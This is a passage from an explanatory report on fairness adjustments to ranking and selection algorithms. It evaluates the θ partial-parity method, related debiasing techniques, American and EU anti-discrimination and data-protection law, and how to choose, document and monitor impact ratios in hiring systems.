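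To estimate how much ranking quality was lost, the paper compared each new ranking with the raw one. Its main measure, NDCG, adds up the raw scores of the people near the top, giving the highest places the most weight, and divides the result by the total for the raw ranking. The weighted total was at most 3.9% lower than the raw ranking's at θ = 0.5 and at most 10.1% lower at θ = 1. This measure treats the raw scores as perfectly correct, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption.

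The second experiment used real data on 21,792 American law students, with their law school admission test scores as the raw scores. Fewer than 6% of the students were Black, and their scores were markedly lower than those of other groups. With the raw scores, the disparity measure for Black students reached 0.8 only at rank 21,300, when almost everyone had a place. At θ = 1, it first reached 0.8 at rank 100, dipped below that level a few times, and stayed above it from rank 7,600 on. For a class of 500, the measure rose from less than 0.2 with the raw scores to about 1 at θ = 1.

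Ranking quality fell by at most 1.2%, or roughly half a point on a scale that goes up to 48, which is impressive for full parity. But the tests on the law students used only θ = 0 and θ = 1, so the intermediate settings, which are the algorithm's main appeal, were not tested on real data.

### Shares of places and selection rates

The disparity measure in these experiments divides a group's share of the people selected by its share of the population, which is different from the impact ratio. If two groups are equally large and one gets 40% of the places, the measure is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The impact ratio compares that 40% with the other group's 60%, which gives 0.67 and fails the four-fifths rule. The authors nevertheless treat 0.8 on their measure as the American legal threshold.

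In the college example, the disparity measure happens to equal θ. A college that relied on this measure would set θ to 0.8 and believe it had met the four-fifths rule, but its impact ratio would be 0.67.

The size of the error depends on the size of the group. With two groups, if r is the disparity measure and p is the disadvantaged group's share of the population,

impact ratio = r(1 − p) / (1 − rp)

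If the group makes up 6% of the population, a disparity measure of 0.8 means an impact ratio of 0.79, so the mistake hardly affects the results for Black law students. It affects the invented data more, because if one of six equal-sized groups has a measure of 0.8, its selection rate is at most 0.77 of the highest group's rate, and lower if other groups also trail the highest.

### Why group 6 stayed behind

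The result for group 6 is a more serious problem. At θ = 1 all six groups should have the same distribution, so each should get about a sixth of the places however many people the organisation selects. But group 6 reached 0.8 only at rank 91,000 out of 100,000, hardly better than rank 95,000 on the raw scores.

Zehlike and colleagues explain that the program only approximates the continuous theory. They conclude that the method does not perform well for small groups, and Hacker and colleagues later put the minimum size at several hundred people. But group 6 was well above that minimum, with more than 16,000 members.

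The paper also mentions that the program has difficulty with groups whose scores vary too little, which seems a likelier cause. The raw scores were whole numbers, so thousands of people may have had only a few different scores among them. If the program moves everyone with the same score together, it cannot spread such a group over a wider distribution. In a footnote, the paper suggests adding a little random noise to clustered scores.

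The program even changed rankings it should have left alone. At θ = 0, where the new scores should equal the old ones, only about 75% of the new top 2,000 people in the invented data had been in the original top 2,000. Among the law students, the figure was about 72% for the top 600. The authors advise using the raw scores for θ = 0. That solves the problem at 0, but at θ = 0.1 a user still could not tell how much of the reshuffling was intended.

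### Partial repair, minimum shares and limits in training

Feldman and colleagues (2014) had already built a setting like θ. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, they proposed to "repair" the data that a model learns from. In an invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. Full repair gives both groups an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625.

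For a partial repair, they move each value a fraction λ of the way to the target distribution. With a single score, this is the same formula as T^θ, although their target distribution minimises absolute distances instead of squared ones. They also describe a version that moves people by rank, but it can reverse the order of two members of the same group. The newer algorithm mainly adds a way to treat several scores at once, separate settings for different groups and a theorem about squared distances.

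*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (Del Barrio et al., 2018) proposes fully repairing the scores of randomly chosen people and leaving the rest unchanged, instead of moving everyone's score part of the way. Del Barrio and colleagues could not show that, when everyone's score is moved, a larger λ brings the groups closer in total variation, which measures how well someone could guess a person's group from the new score. Random repair gives better control over this distance, but two members of the same group with the same raw score can get different results by chance.

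FA*IR, a ranking method that Zehlike published with other co-authors in 2017, requires the top of a ranking to include at least a set proportion of people from a protected group, with some allowance for chance. If the group already exceeds that minimum, FA*IR leaves the ranking alone, so it cannot pull down a group that does unexpectedly well. The user also states the desired share directly, whereas a user of θ has to calculate what share a given setting will produce.

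For a single yes-or-no decision, moving the scores is equivalent to giving each group its own cut-off, as the college table shows, so one could choose the cut-offs directly. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) describes a method that does this, FairBayes. The user sets the largest acceptable gap in selection rates, and a quick search finds the cut-offs that stay within it with the smallest loss of accuracy. Adjusted scores are more useful when a decision has more than two outcomes, for example when a bank uses them to set interest rates as well as to approve loans.

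A developer can also impose the limit while training the model. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) limits the impact ratio itself, so that each group's selection rate must be at least δ times the other's, and the user can set δ to 0.8. Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, instead limit how strongly the model's results depend on a protected attribute. Their measure also works for attributes with many values, such as age, so the user does not have to divide people into groups. Limits imposed during training tend to reduce accuracy less than correcting a finished model does, according to Sakata and Fukuchi, but the developer has to retrain the model for every new limit.

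### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to avoid that choice between accuracy and flexibility. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) describes a single model that learns a line of versions, from the most accurate to the fairest, and the user picks a point on the line when using it. Sakata and Fukuchi train a model so that correcting it afterwards reduces its accuracy less. They proved that relaxing the limit on the gap gains more accuracy if people's data lie close to the boundary between acceptance and rejection in the fairest version of the model, so they train the model to place the data near that boundary. In their experiments, the trade-off between accuracy and fairness was about as good as with limits imposed during training, and sometimes better. One training run served every level of fairness.

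The theory behind θ has also become more secure. According to Sakata and Fukuchi, Fukuchi showed in 2025 that adjusting a single predictor afterwards can produce all the best partly fair predictors of a numerical score. There is still no complete theory for yes-or-no decisions. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that the mixture of raw and fair scores with θ = 1 − √α is also the best one under a relaxed form of counterfactual fairness. Counterfactual fairness requires a person's score to be the same as if they had belonged to another group.

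The algorithm of Zehlike and colleagues requires each applicant's group, which decision-makers often don't know. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) extended partial parity to this case. Its method, FAUST, estimates from a person's other data how likely they are to belong to each group, and uses this estimate together with the raw score. A common shortcut is to guess each person's group and correct the score as if the guess were right, but in the paper's example this left the gap between the groups in place. FAUST handles only two groups. On data about law students and about crime in American communities, it did at least as well as earlier methods that also work when people's groups are unknown.

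They also compare two ways of going halfway to parity. One moves everybody part of the way, as θ does. The other gives some people exactly the same score as their counterparts in the other group and leaves everyone else's score unchanged. The second method starts with the people whose scores need the smallest change, so those with the largest gaps are not moved until late. In their tests, moving everybody part of the way gave better results, even on the measure that the other method was designed to improve. *FairPOT* (2025) offers another variant, which moves only an adjustable portion of one group's scores towards the other's.

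*EquiPy* (2025), a free software package, adjusts for several protected attributes one after another, for example sex and then ethnicity, so the user does not need to create a separate group for every combination. This should help with small groups, which were a problem for the older algorithm. *Optimal Transport under Group Fairness Constraints* (2026) deals with matching problems and lets the user set the number of matches between each pair of groups.

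Even so, a correction may not help in practice. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a popular tool that gives groups separate cut-offs, in eight evaluations ranging from farm loans to health care. The tool reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the gap in selection rates was above 20 percentage points, but worsened it in 3 of 4 cases where the gap was below 5 points. The five failures among the large gaps disappeared when Narla either left out very small groups or chose the cut-offs on separate data. The tool also gave different results when Narla ran it twice on the same data, because it sometimes picks between two cut-offs at random.

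The methods that correct finished scores all treat the same score differently depending on the person's group, or on an estimate of it. Two papers on choosing the best k candidates, *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (2025) and *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026), avoid this by looking for a new scoring formula close to the old one. For instance, a college that combines grades and test scores would shift the weights slightly until the 500 best applicants roughly reflected the groups' shares of all applicants, and would then use those weights for everybody. If one group does much worse on both grades and tests, changing the weights has a limited effect. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* cites *Ricci* and gives a reason to accept that limitation, which is that using different criteria for different groups may be illegal.

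## Legal limits on adjusting scores by group

In the United States, an employer that uses different criteria for different groups usually breaks the law. When Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, it also added § 703(l), which forbids employers to adjust scores on "employment related tests" because of race, sex, religion, color or national origin when choosing whom to hire or promote. Employers also may not use different cut-offs for different groups or "otherwise alter the results" (U.S. Code, 2011).

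### Race-norming

Congress wanted to stop a practice called race-norming. Public employment offices had been reporting applicants' results on a general aptitude test as ranks within their own racial group, so a Black applicant who beat 80% of Black applicants looked the same to an employer as a white applicant who beat 80% of white applicants. With a single score and θ = 1, Zehlike and colleagues' algorithm does much the same, since it keeps people's ranks within their group and gives every group the same score distribution.

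*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) cites two decisions in which courts read the ban broadly. In 2001, a federal appeals court found that equalising the average scores of racial groups would be race-norming, as would adding ten points to every Black candidate's score. In 2006, another federal appeals court held that the city of Shreveport had in effect used different cut-offs by separating its civil service exam scores by race and sex.

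Even a low θ adjusts scores on the basis of race, which § 703(l) prohibits however small the adjustment. Suppose two equally large racial groups average 60 and 50 points on a test, with the same spread. A θ of 0.1 lowers every score in the first group by half a point and raises every score in the second by half a point.

Adjusting scores by race may be illegal even when it would improve predictions. Bent imagines a city that promotes firefighters on a written exam and a field test, each worth half the marks. The written exam predicts success well only for white candidates, and the field test does so only for nonwhite candidates. The city could predict better by making the written exam worth 75% for white candidates and 25% for everyone else, but Bent concludes that this would violate Title VII. Courts have been more lenient about physical tests, and have let employers require 30 push-ups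 from men and 14 from women because the two standards are equally demanding.

An employer might argue that § 703(l) does not apply because its model is not a test. Kim suggests in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that this argument could succeed for a model that relies on historical information, such as a résumé, instead of people's responses to set tasks. She also notes that § 703(l) covers only hiring and promotion. But the general ban on disparate treatment would still apply, and Kim thinks that transforming scores by race to get proportional outcomes would probably be unlawful. The same is probably true if the employer estimates an applicant's race from other data, as some newer methods do, because the estimate is then the reason for the adjustment.

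### New Haven's discarded exams

An employer that discovers a large disparity might prefer to abandon the test. New Haven gave its firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58.1% of white candidates passed, compared with 31.6% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates, which gives impact ratios of 0.54 and 0.34. The city feared a disparate impact claim and threw out the results. Eighteen firefighters, seventeen of them white and one Hispanic, sued.

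The firefighters won *Ricci v. DeStefano* by five votes to four. Dorf (2009) explained in *The Supreme Court Decides the New Haven Firefighter Case* that an employer may discard test results because of race to avoid a disparate impact claim only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for fearing one.

Everybody agreed that the disparity in exam results was large enough for the first step of a disparate impact case. But the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) held that a significant statistical disparity, "and nothing more", is far from a strong basis for expecting to lose such a case. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally effective alternative that discriminated less. According to Employer Law Report's *Supreme Court Rules for White Firefighters* (2009), the majority did not define how strong the evidence must be, and Justice Ginsburg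 objected in dissent that the new standard created a barrier for employers.

The impact ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether an employer may act on it. Suppose two employers each have 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The first has a ratio of 0.40, but it has a good study showing that its test predicts performance, and nobody has found an alternative. The second has a ratio of 0.75 and bought its test without checking whether it predicted performance. Both gaps are statistically significant, but only the second employer has much reason to expect to lose a disparate impact case.

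A very large gap can help the employer indirectly because it is harder to explain and easier to reduce, but the employer still has to produce evidence of both.

Such evidence is awkward to use because the employer has to build a plaintiff's case against itself. If the evidence is an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, the employer can use that model for the next round of applicants. A strong basis also seems to allow an employer only to discard results, because Section 703(l) contains no exception for rescoring them, however strong the evidence.

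The narrow view of impact liability that the Office of Legal Counsel adopted in 2026 would make the defence even rarer. If only practices with no plausible connection to the job are unlawful, an employer with an ordinary test can hardly have a strong basis for fearing liability, which leaves less room for race-conscious corrections. The Office also points out that the Court has never decided whether a strong basis in evidence would satisfy the Constitution.

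### Students for Fair Admissions and Ames

In *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court applied the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public bodies, and Title VI, which binds institutions that take federal money.

The decision against Harvard rules out one of Zehlike and colleagues' main examples for most American colleges, at least where the groups are racial. Their paper predates the decision and relied on older cases that allowed race to count as part of a holistic review. Harvard lost even though its admissions officers reviewed applications individually and holistically.

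The decision affects private employers and lenders less directly, because it did not interpret Title VII or the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants because of race. But Justice Gorsuch, concurring, linked the wording of Title VI to that of Title VII. In 1979 and 1987 the Court had allowed employers some voluntary affirmative action. The Office of Legal Counsel writes that "some might argue" that recent decisions have fatally undercut this permission, though it does not quite adopt the argument.

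*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) ended the extra burden that several appeals courts had placed on majority-group plaintiffs, so a white or male applicant whose score an algorithm lowered can sue on the same terms as anyone else. Such an applicant may also find the case unusually easy to prove, because the system's records would show how many points the applicant lost and why.

Ho and Xiang (2020) had looked for a safer legal basis before these decisions. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, they warned that courts would probably treat many fairness techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action", and that the university cases did not allow fixed numerical weights for race. They based their approach instead on government contracting case law, which Stanford HAI explains has long permitted explicit racial and gender preferences. An organisation would set its correction in proportion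 to its own responsibility for past discrimination. For example, if a city's past discrimination accounted for 4 points of a 10-point gap, the city could justify a θ of 0.4.

That would tie the size of the correction to the strength of its justification, but the law now leaves little room for this. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes recent decisions that allow race-based remedies only for "specific, identified instances" of unlawful discrimination. Even a city that met this standard would still face the prohibition in § 703(l) if it adjusted hiring test scores by race.

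### Four preferences for women

EU law generally bans direct discrimination but makes an exception for *positive action*, which covers measures that help a disadvantaged group compete on equal terms. The Court of Justice worked out much of the exception's scope in four cases about preferences for women. Poe and El Mestari (2024) analyse these cases in *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination*.

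In *Kalanke* (1995), a man and a woman applied to become a section manager in Bremen's parks department. A conciliation board found them equally qualified, and a local law then gave the woman priority because women were underrepresented. The Court held that the law could not give women automatic and unconditional priority, because this replaced equal opportunity with an equal result.

In *Marschall* (1997), a German state also preferred women over equally qualified men when promoting teachers, but its rule had a "savings clause" that made an exception if a man's individual qualities tipped the balance in his favour. The Court accepted this rule, reasoning that stereotypes often lead employers to choose the man when two candidates are equally qualified, and that a preference for the woman can counteract this bias. But each man must be guaranteed an objective assessment, and the preference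 must give way if that assessment favours him.

The rules in *Badeck* (2000) reserved training places for women and guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where they were underrepresented. The court upheld them because they helped women compete without deciding who got the job.

*Abrahamsson* (2000) concerned a professorship at the University of Gothenburg. After its first choice withdrew, the university appointed a woman whom the selection board had ranked below a man. Swedish rules allowed this if she was sufficiently qualified and the difference between their qualifications was not too great. The Court rejected the preference and held that limiting it to a fixed number of posts would not make it lawful. But it accepted that an employer may prefer a candidate of the underrepresented sex when the two candidates' merits are substantially equivalent, again provided that each candidate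 is assessed objectively.

All four cases were about sex and employment, so it is less certain how the Court would treat a preference based on ethnicity, or one in lending.

### A flexible θ and a human reviewer

Zehlike and colleagues argue that their algorithm can meet these requirements. They point out that it does not impose a fixed quota and that the adjusted scores still depend on people's qualifications. They consider it necessary and sufficient for a human to make the final decision, with some leeway to overrule the scores.

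Suppose equal numbers of men and women take a hiring test. The men average 60 points and the women 50, with the same spread. Setting θ to 0.5 subtracts 2.5 points from each man's score and adds 2.5 to each woman's. A man with 70 points then has 67.5, and a woman with 66 has 68.5 and ranks above him. Before the adjustment, she was four points behind him on the employer's measure of merit, so the adjustment looks more like *Abrahamsson* than *Marschall*.

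A low enough θ would only break ties. If scores are whole numbers, any positive θ below 0.1 raises women's scores relative to men's by less than one point, so a woman overtakes only men who had the same score. If the test is imprecise, a court might accept that candidates within three points of each other are substantially equivalent. Any θ below 0.4 would then stay within that margin.

The degree of adjustment therefore matters under EU law, as Zehlike and colleagues would expect. But the limit depends on how far apart two candidates are, and a poor impact ratio does not raise it. In this example, the permitted settings would leave more than 60% of the gap between the groups' averages.

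Human review does not solve this, because *Marschall* requires a guarantee that a better-qualified man will prevail, and some leeway to overrule the scores does not guarantee that. A reviewer who sees only the adjusted scores would think that the woman with 66 points had done better than the man with 70. A reviewer who sees the raw scores and always restores the better-qualified man complies with *Marschall*, but cancels the adjustment except where candidates are equal or nearly equal. The claim about quotas also fails at θ = 1, where the result matches a proportional quota.

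Poe and El Mestari go further and call systems that correct for parity a "high-tech evasion" of settled law. They argue that these systems never assess candidates objectively, so there is no real tie between candidates to break.

This assumes that the uncorrected scores are objective. If the test understates women's ability by five points, adding five points makes the assessment more accurate, and the woman with 66 points is more able than the man with 70. None of the four cases was decided on such evidence. An employer that has it would be safer fixing the test, since a correction by sex still treats men and women with the same score differently.

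In car insurance, correcting scores by group can produce the discrimination it is meant to prevent. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled that sex may not determine insurance prices, although women are safer drivers on average. Zehlike and colleagues suggest that insurers could comply by setting θ to 1, which gives men's and women's risk scores the same distribution. But if the raw scores depend only on driving record and type of car, a man and a woman with identical records and cars start with the same score, and the woman would pay more after the adjustment because of her sex. The insurer would do better to leave the scores alone, since European Commission guidelines allow factors that correlate with sex if they are genuine risk factors in their own right.

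### Changing the design or changing the results

Under *Ricci*, employers may still consider race while designing a test to offer everyone a fair opportunity, before they give it. Zehlike and colleagues read the American and European cases as allowing re-ranking at this "test-design stage", and they propose applying θ to the scores in the training data.

The developer could do this in two legally very different ways. One is to correct the old scores, train a model on them without race, and then score every new applicant with the same formula. The other is to work out a map for each group during design and apply it to new applicants according to their race. In the second case, an applicant in June loses points because of her race even if the developer settled the map in March. Section 703(l) forbids adjusting scores by race and makes no exception for adjustments planned in advance.

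American scholars disagree about the first approach. Bent considers how affirmative action law might justify a model that takes race into account. According to Kim, he assumes that every such model is disparate treatment unless the employer can justify it. She thinks this assumption puts a heavy burden on developers, many of whom have not discriminated against anyone.

Suppose, she writes, that supervisors consistently rated Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues. A developer who removes those ratings from the training data is acting with race in mind. White applicants might have had a better chance under the old model, but they were never entitled to that unfair advantage.

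Kim's other main example is a health-care algorithm that selected patients for extra help. Its designers measured need by medical spending. Black patients used less care than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Researchers showed that the disparity shrank greatly when the algorithm predicted chronic conditions instead of spending, and that the algorithm still predicted well.

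Kim adds that developers make so many choices that there is no single correct model to serve as a baseline. If one model would have selected an applicant and an equally good model rejects her, she cannot easily show that race deprived her of something she was entitled to.

Kim acknowledges limits to this argument. A developer who used race during training to find close proxies for it, and then used those proxies to exclude Black applicants, would be discriminating intentionally even though the finished model doesn't take race as an input. She is also unsure about software that automatically removes features until a disparity is small enough. The resulting model is easier to defend if its designers can explain why each removed feature was unreliable or unfair than if they simply wanted proportional results.

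The Office of Legal Counsel's rule is stricter. It bars race-neutral changes meant to alter the racial balance. The last column of the table applies this rule to changes that the Office does not discuss.

| Change to a hiring model | Uses the applicant's race to score them? | Kim's view | Office of Legal Counsel's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing racially biased supervisor ratings | No | Lawful | Probably lawful if the aim is accuracy |
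| Predicting a different outcome to avoid an unfair disparity | No | Lawful | Doubtful |
| Removing features automatically until the gap is small | No | Uncertain | Unlawful |
| Using a separate score map for each racial group | Yes | Probably unlawful | Unlawful |

Both sides agree about the separate score maps, and probably about the biased ratings. The main dispute is whether a developer with two equally good designs may choose one because its disparity is smaller. Kim's argument about baselines supports the developer. The Office relies partly on *Callais*, the voting case, and on a dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. These are fairly weak authority for a rule about designing hiring tests, given what *Ricci* allows. The pending case on Montgomery County's schools may provide better authority for one side or the other.

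### Sensitive data in the EU

An organisation has to know or estimate each person's group to correct scores by group, or even to calculate an impact ratio. American organisations routinely collect this information. In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An employer there can therefore measure a disparity between men and women much more easily than one between ethnic groups.

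In 2024, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act created an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Providers are the companies that develop a system or have it developed, so the exception did not cover an employer or bank that only used somebody else's system. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines this exception.

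In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to providers and users of all AI systems and models, according to a Council of the European Union document. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities advised that such processing should still be allowed only where strictly necessary and that its scope should stay narrow, the National Law Review reported.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may still process sensitive data. Organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems, may now do so if it is strictly necessary to deal with bias that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article does not require this second group to look for bias.

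An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must protect the data, limit access to it and not pass it to anyone else. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions apply on top of the GDPR's rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act otherwise leaves the GDPR unchanged, with one further exception.

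The permission takes effect before many of the duties it is meant to support. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same amendments moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, providers should be able to start working on bias before then.

Article 4a suits an audit, or a repair of the training data after which the developer deletes the sensitive information. It suits θ less well, because the algorithm needs every new applicant's group for as long as the system runs. An organisation would have to show that this continued use was strictly necessary, which would be hard if a model trained once on corrected data worked nearly as well. Article 4a also lifts a restriction only in data protection law. A bank that is allowed to record its borrowers' ethnicity to measure a gap in approval rates still needs a justification under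 discrimination law before it scores them differently.

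## Choosing the level of group fairness for a selection system

Neither American nor European law sets a safe impact ratio. A higher ratio usually means less legal risk, but when raising it reduces accuracy, the law doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up. The designer has to choose a ratio and be ready to explain the choice.

### The job, the stage and the comparison group

The designer first has to decide what to measure, because the same system can do well on one measure and badly on another. An American employer needs the impact ratio, which the agencies' guidelines use, and the gap in standard errors, which most courts use. An employer in Europe may also need each group's share of the people rejected.

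The impact ratio divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, which may not be the majority. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, calculates it this way instead of always comparing with white men. If an employer selects 30% of Asian women, 25% of white men and 21% of Black men, the ratio for Black men is 0.84 against white men but 0.70 against Asian women.

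The ratio also has to be calculated separately for each job. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games from the same vendor, pymetrics, whose models then recommended some of them. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

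But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. They counted a position only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to these positions. The American guidelines apply to each job separately, so an employer that relies on its vendor's pooled ratio may be badly misinformed.

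Pooling the stages of a selection process can also hide disparities. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But at the shortlisting stage, the ratio between the sexes' selection rates was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 for full-time jobs.

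Sometimes it is unclear who counts as an applicant. Raghavan and Kim describe software that searches a job platform and recommends ten people to a recruiter. Nobody has applied, so the pool could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or only people with the right qualifications. A designer should settle the pool and the cut-off before seeing any results, since it is tempting to choose those that give the best ratio. If recruiters work down a ranked list until somebody accepts the job, a ratio calculated at one cut-off is a poor guide to whom they hire.

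### Accuracy and the impact ratio on one chart

The designer can then plot each model's accuracy against its impact ratio. Suppose an employer has trained six models for the same job and measured how strongly each model's scores correlate with performance.

| Model | Correlation with performance | Impact ratio | Correlation lost per 0.1 gained in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.62 | – |
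| 2 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.80 | Worse than model 3 on both counts |

(Each figure in the last column compares a model with the one above it.)

The employer can rule out models 1 and 6. Model 2 is as accurate as model 1 with a smaller disparity, so a plaintiff could use it against an employer that kept model 1. Moving to models 3 and 4 reduces accuracy slightly, and moving from 4 to 5 reduces it by about six times as much for the same reduction in disparity. Model 4 is therefore a sensible choice, and the employer has a good reason not to reduce the disparity further.

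The bend in the curve may be less clear in practice, because each correlation has a standard error of about 0.03 when the validation study has 1,000 employees, although comparisons between models tested on the same people are more precise. Some curves, such as the one for θ with accurate raw scores, have no bend. The loss there grows smoothly, with 1% of the total coming in the first tenth of the way and 19% in the last tenth. Without a bend, the designer has to decide how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth.

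In American hiring, where the law forbids scoring groups differently, the designer has to move along the curve by choosing among models. Vendors offer tools for this. Rottman (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, tested one on recorded video interviews. It adds a penalty for group differences to the quantity that training minimises, which in its general form is

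prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' scores

Training with λ = 0 applies no penalty, and a higher λ makes the gap between groups smaller but the model less accurate. The finished model does not need an applicant's group as an input. Hirevue advertises the method to employers in *Breaking new ground in bias mitigation*. According to Bommasani and colleagues, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used Hirevue's algorithms by May 2023, though not necessarily with this penalty.

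*Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* warns that statistical adjustments of this kind must create predictive bias, meaning that the same score predicts different performance in different groups. They may also penalise members of racial minorities who would have scored well. This is a real drawback if the performance records are accurate. But if supervisors underrated one group, a model that departs from their ratings may reflect people's actual performance more accurately.

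### The margin above four-fifths

One risk of choosing the most accurate model that just meets the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.8, is that the observed ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply, and the employer selects 20% of the first group. A model with a true ratio of 0.8 selects 16% of the second group on average, but the actual rates vary between hiring rounds, and the observed ratio will be below 0.8 in about half of them.

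To stay at 0.8 or above in 95% of rounds, the second group's true selection rate, p₂, has to satisfy

p₂ − 0.8p₁ = 1.645 × √( [p₂(1 − p₂) + 0.64p₁(1 − p₁)] / n )

where p₁ is the first group's rate and n is the number of applicants in each group. With p₁ = 0.2 and n = 500, p₂ is about 0.198, so the true ratio must be about 0.99. The employer has to aim for near parity to pass a test that tolerates 0.8.

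With more applicants, chance affects selection rates less, so the system needs a smaller safety margin. But courts mostly look at statistical significance, and the same disparity is more likely to be significant when there are more applicants.

| Applicants per group | True ratio needed to satisfy the four-fifths rule 95% of the time | True ratio needed to keep the gap below 1.96 standard errors 95% of the time |
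|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 50,000 | 0.82 | 0.996 |

With 5,000 applicants per group, a model with a selection-rate ratio of 0.86 comfortably satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the gap in selection rates is about 3.6 standard errors, so a court would probably require the employer to justify it. A target ratio of 0.8 is too low for small employers because chance can push their actual ratio below it, and for large employers because courts test whether the gap is statistically significant.

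Even perfect parity is no guarantee. The table counts only the rounds in which the second group falls behind, but either group can. With 500 applicants in each, a model with equal true rates breaks the four-fifths rule about 8% of the time. With five groups of 500, the lowest rate falls below four-fifths of the highest about 40% of the time. (The guidelines' exception for small numbers will excuse many of these cases. With 500 per group, observed rates of 20% and 16% are only 1.6 standard errors apart.)

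The vendor pymetrics tested its models in good faith for a pass-rate ratio above 0.8. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report on a summer 2020 audit of the company in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. For each job, 50 to 100 of the client's best employees played pymetrics' games, and the company trained a model to distinguish them from other players. It then tested the model on more than 10,000 players, with equal numbers from each protected group. The ratio of the lowest group pass rate to the highest had to exceed 0.8 at two different cut-offs. Pymetrics released the best-performing model that passed, or no model if none did.

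The auditors found that the code did what the company claimed, and they tried and failed to get a biased model past the checks. The company paid for the audit, and the auditors agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule. Yet the positions with an adverse impact in Bommasani and colleagues' data come from December 2018 to December 2022, a period that includes the audit.

This probably has several causes. If accuracy and parity conflict, the most accurate model with a ratio above 0.8 will often be only just above it. The players in the test were not the people who later applied for the job. Chance also played a part, since a typical position received about 2,400 applications and fewer than 4% of all applicants said they were Black. A statistically significant gap shows that the true ratio is below 1, but not that it is below 0.8. A higher internal target would have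 reduced all of these problems but made the model somewhat less accurate.

### Recording the choice and monitoring the system

A useful record lists the models the designer considered, the accuracy and impact ratio of each, and the reason for choosing one. At pymetrics, a data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions about each model and explain any significant departure from the standard procedure. A second data scientist reviewed the answers before release. Wilson and colleagues thought this process made serious mistakes hard to overlook, partly because people had to fill in the checklist by hand.

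Raghavan and Kim also want firms to document where their data came from and how they defined success. Before release, firms should check the model's accuracy for each group and whether the same score means the same thing in each, they argue. The timing matters because a developer has performance records for everyone in the training data, but once the system is in use, nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

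A candid record can also be used against the employer. If an American employer writes that it changed a model to reach a racial impact ratio of 0.83, it documents a purpose that the Office of Legal Counsel considers unlawful. European employers have less reason to worry, because searching for a milder alternative is part of their defence.

The chosen level of fairness needs checking once real people apply. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model that produces parity in New York City may not do so in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. Watkins and Chen describe compliance as a cycle in which a firm that finds a workable improvement has to adopt it, document it and assess the result from scratch.

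But frequent checks create false alarms. If each quarterly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in five years is about 64%. The designer should decide in advance what will trigger an investigation, for example two bad quarters in a row or a significant gap over a whole year.

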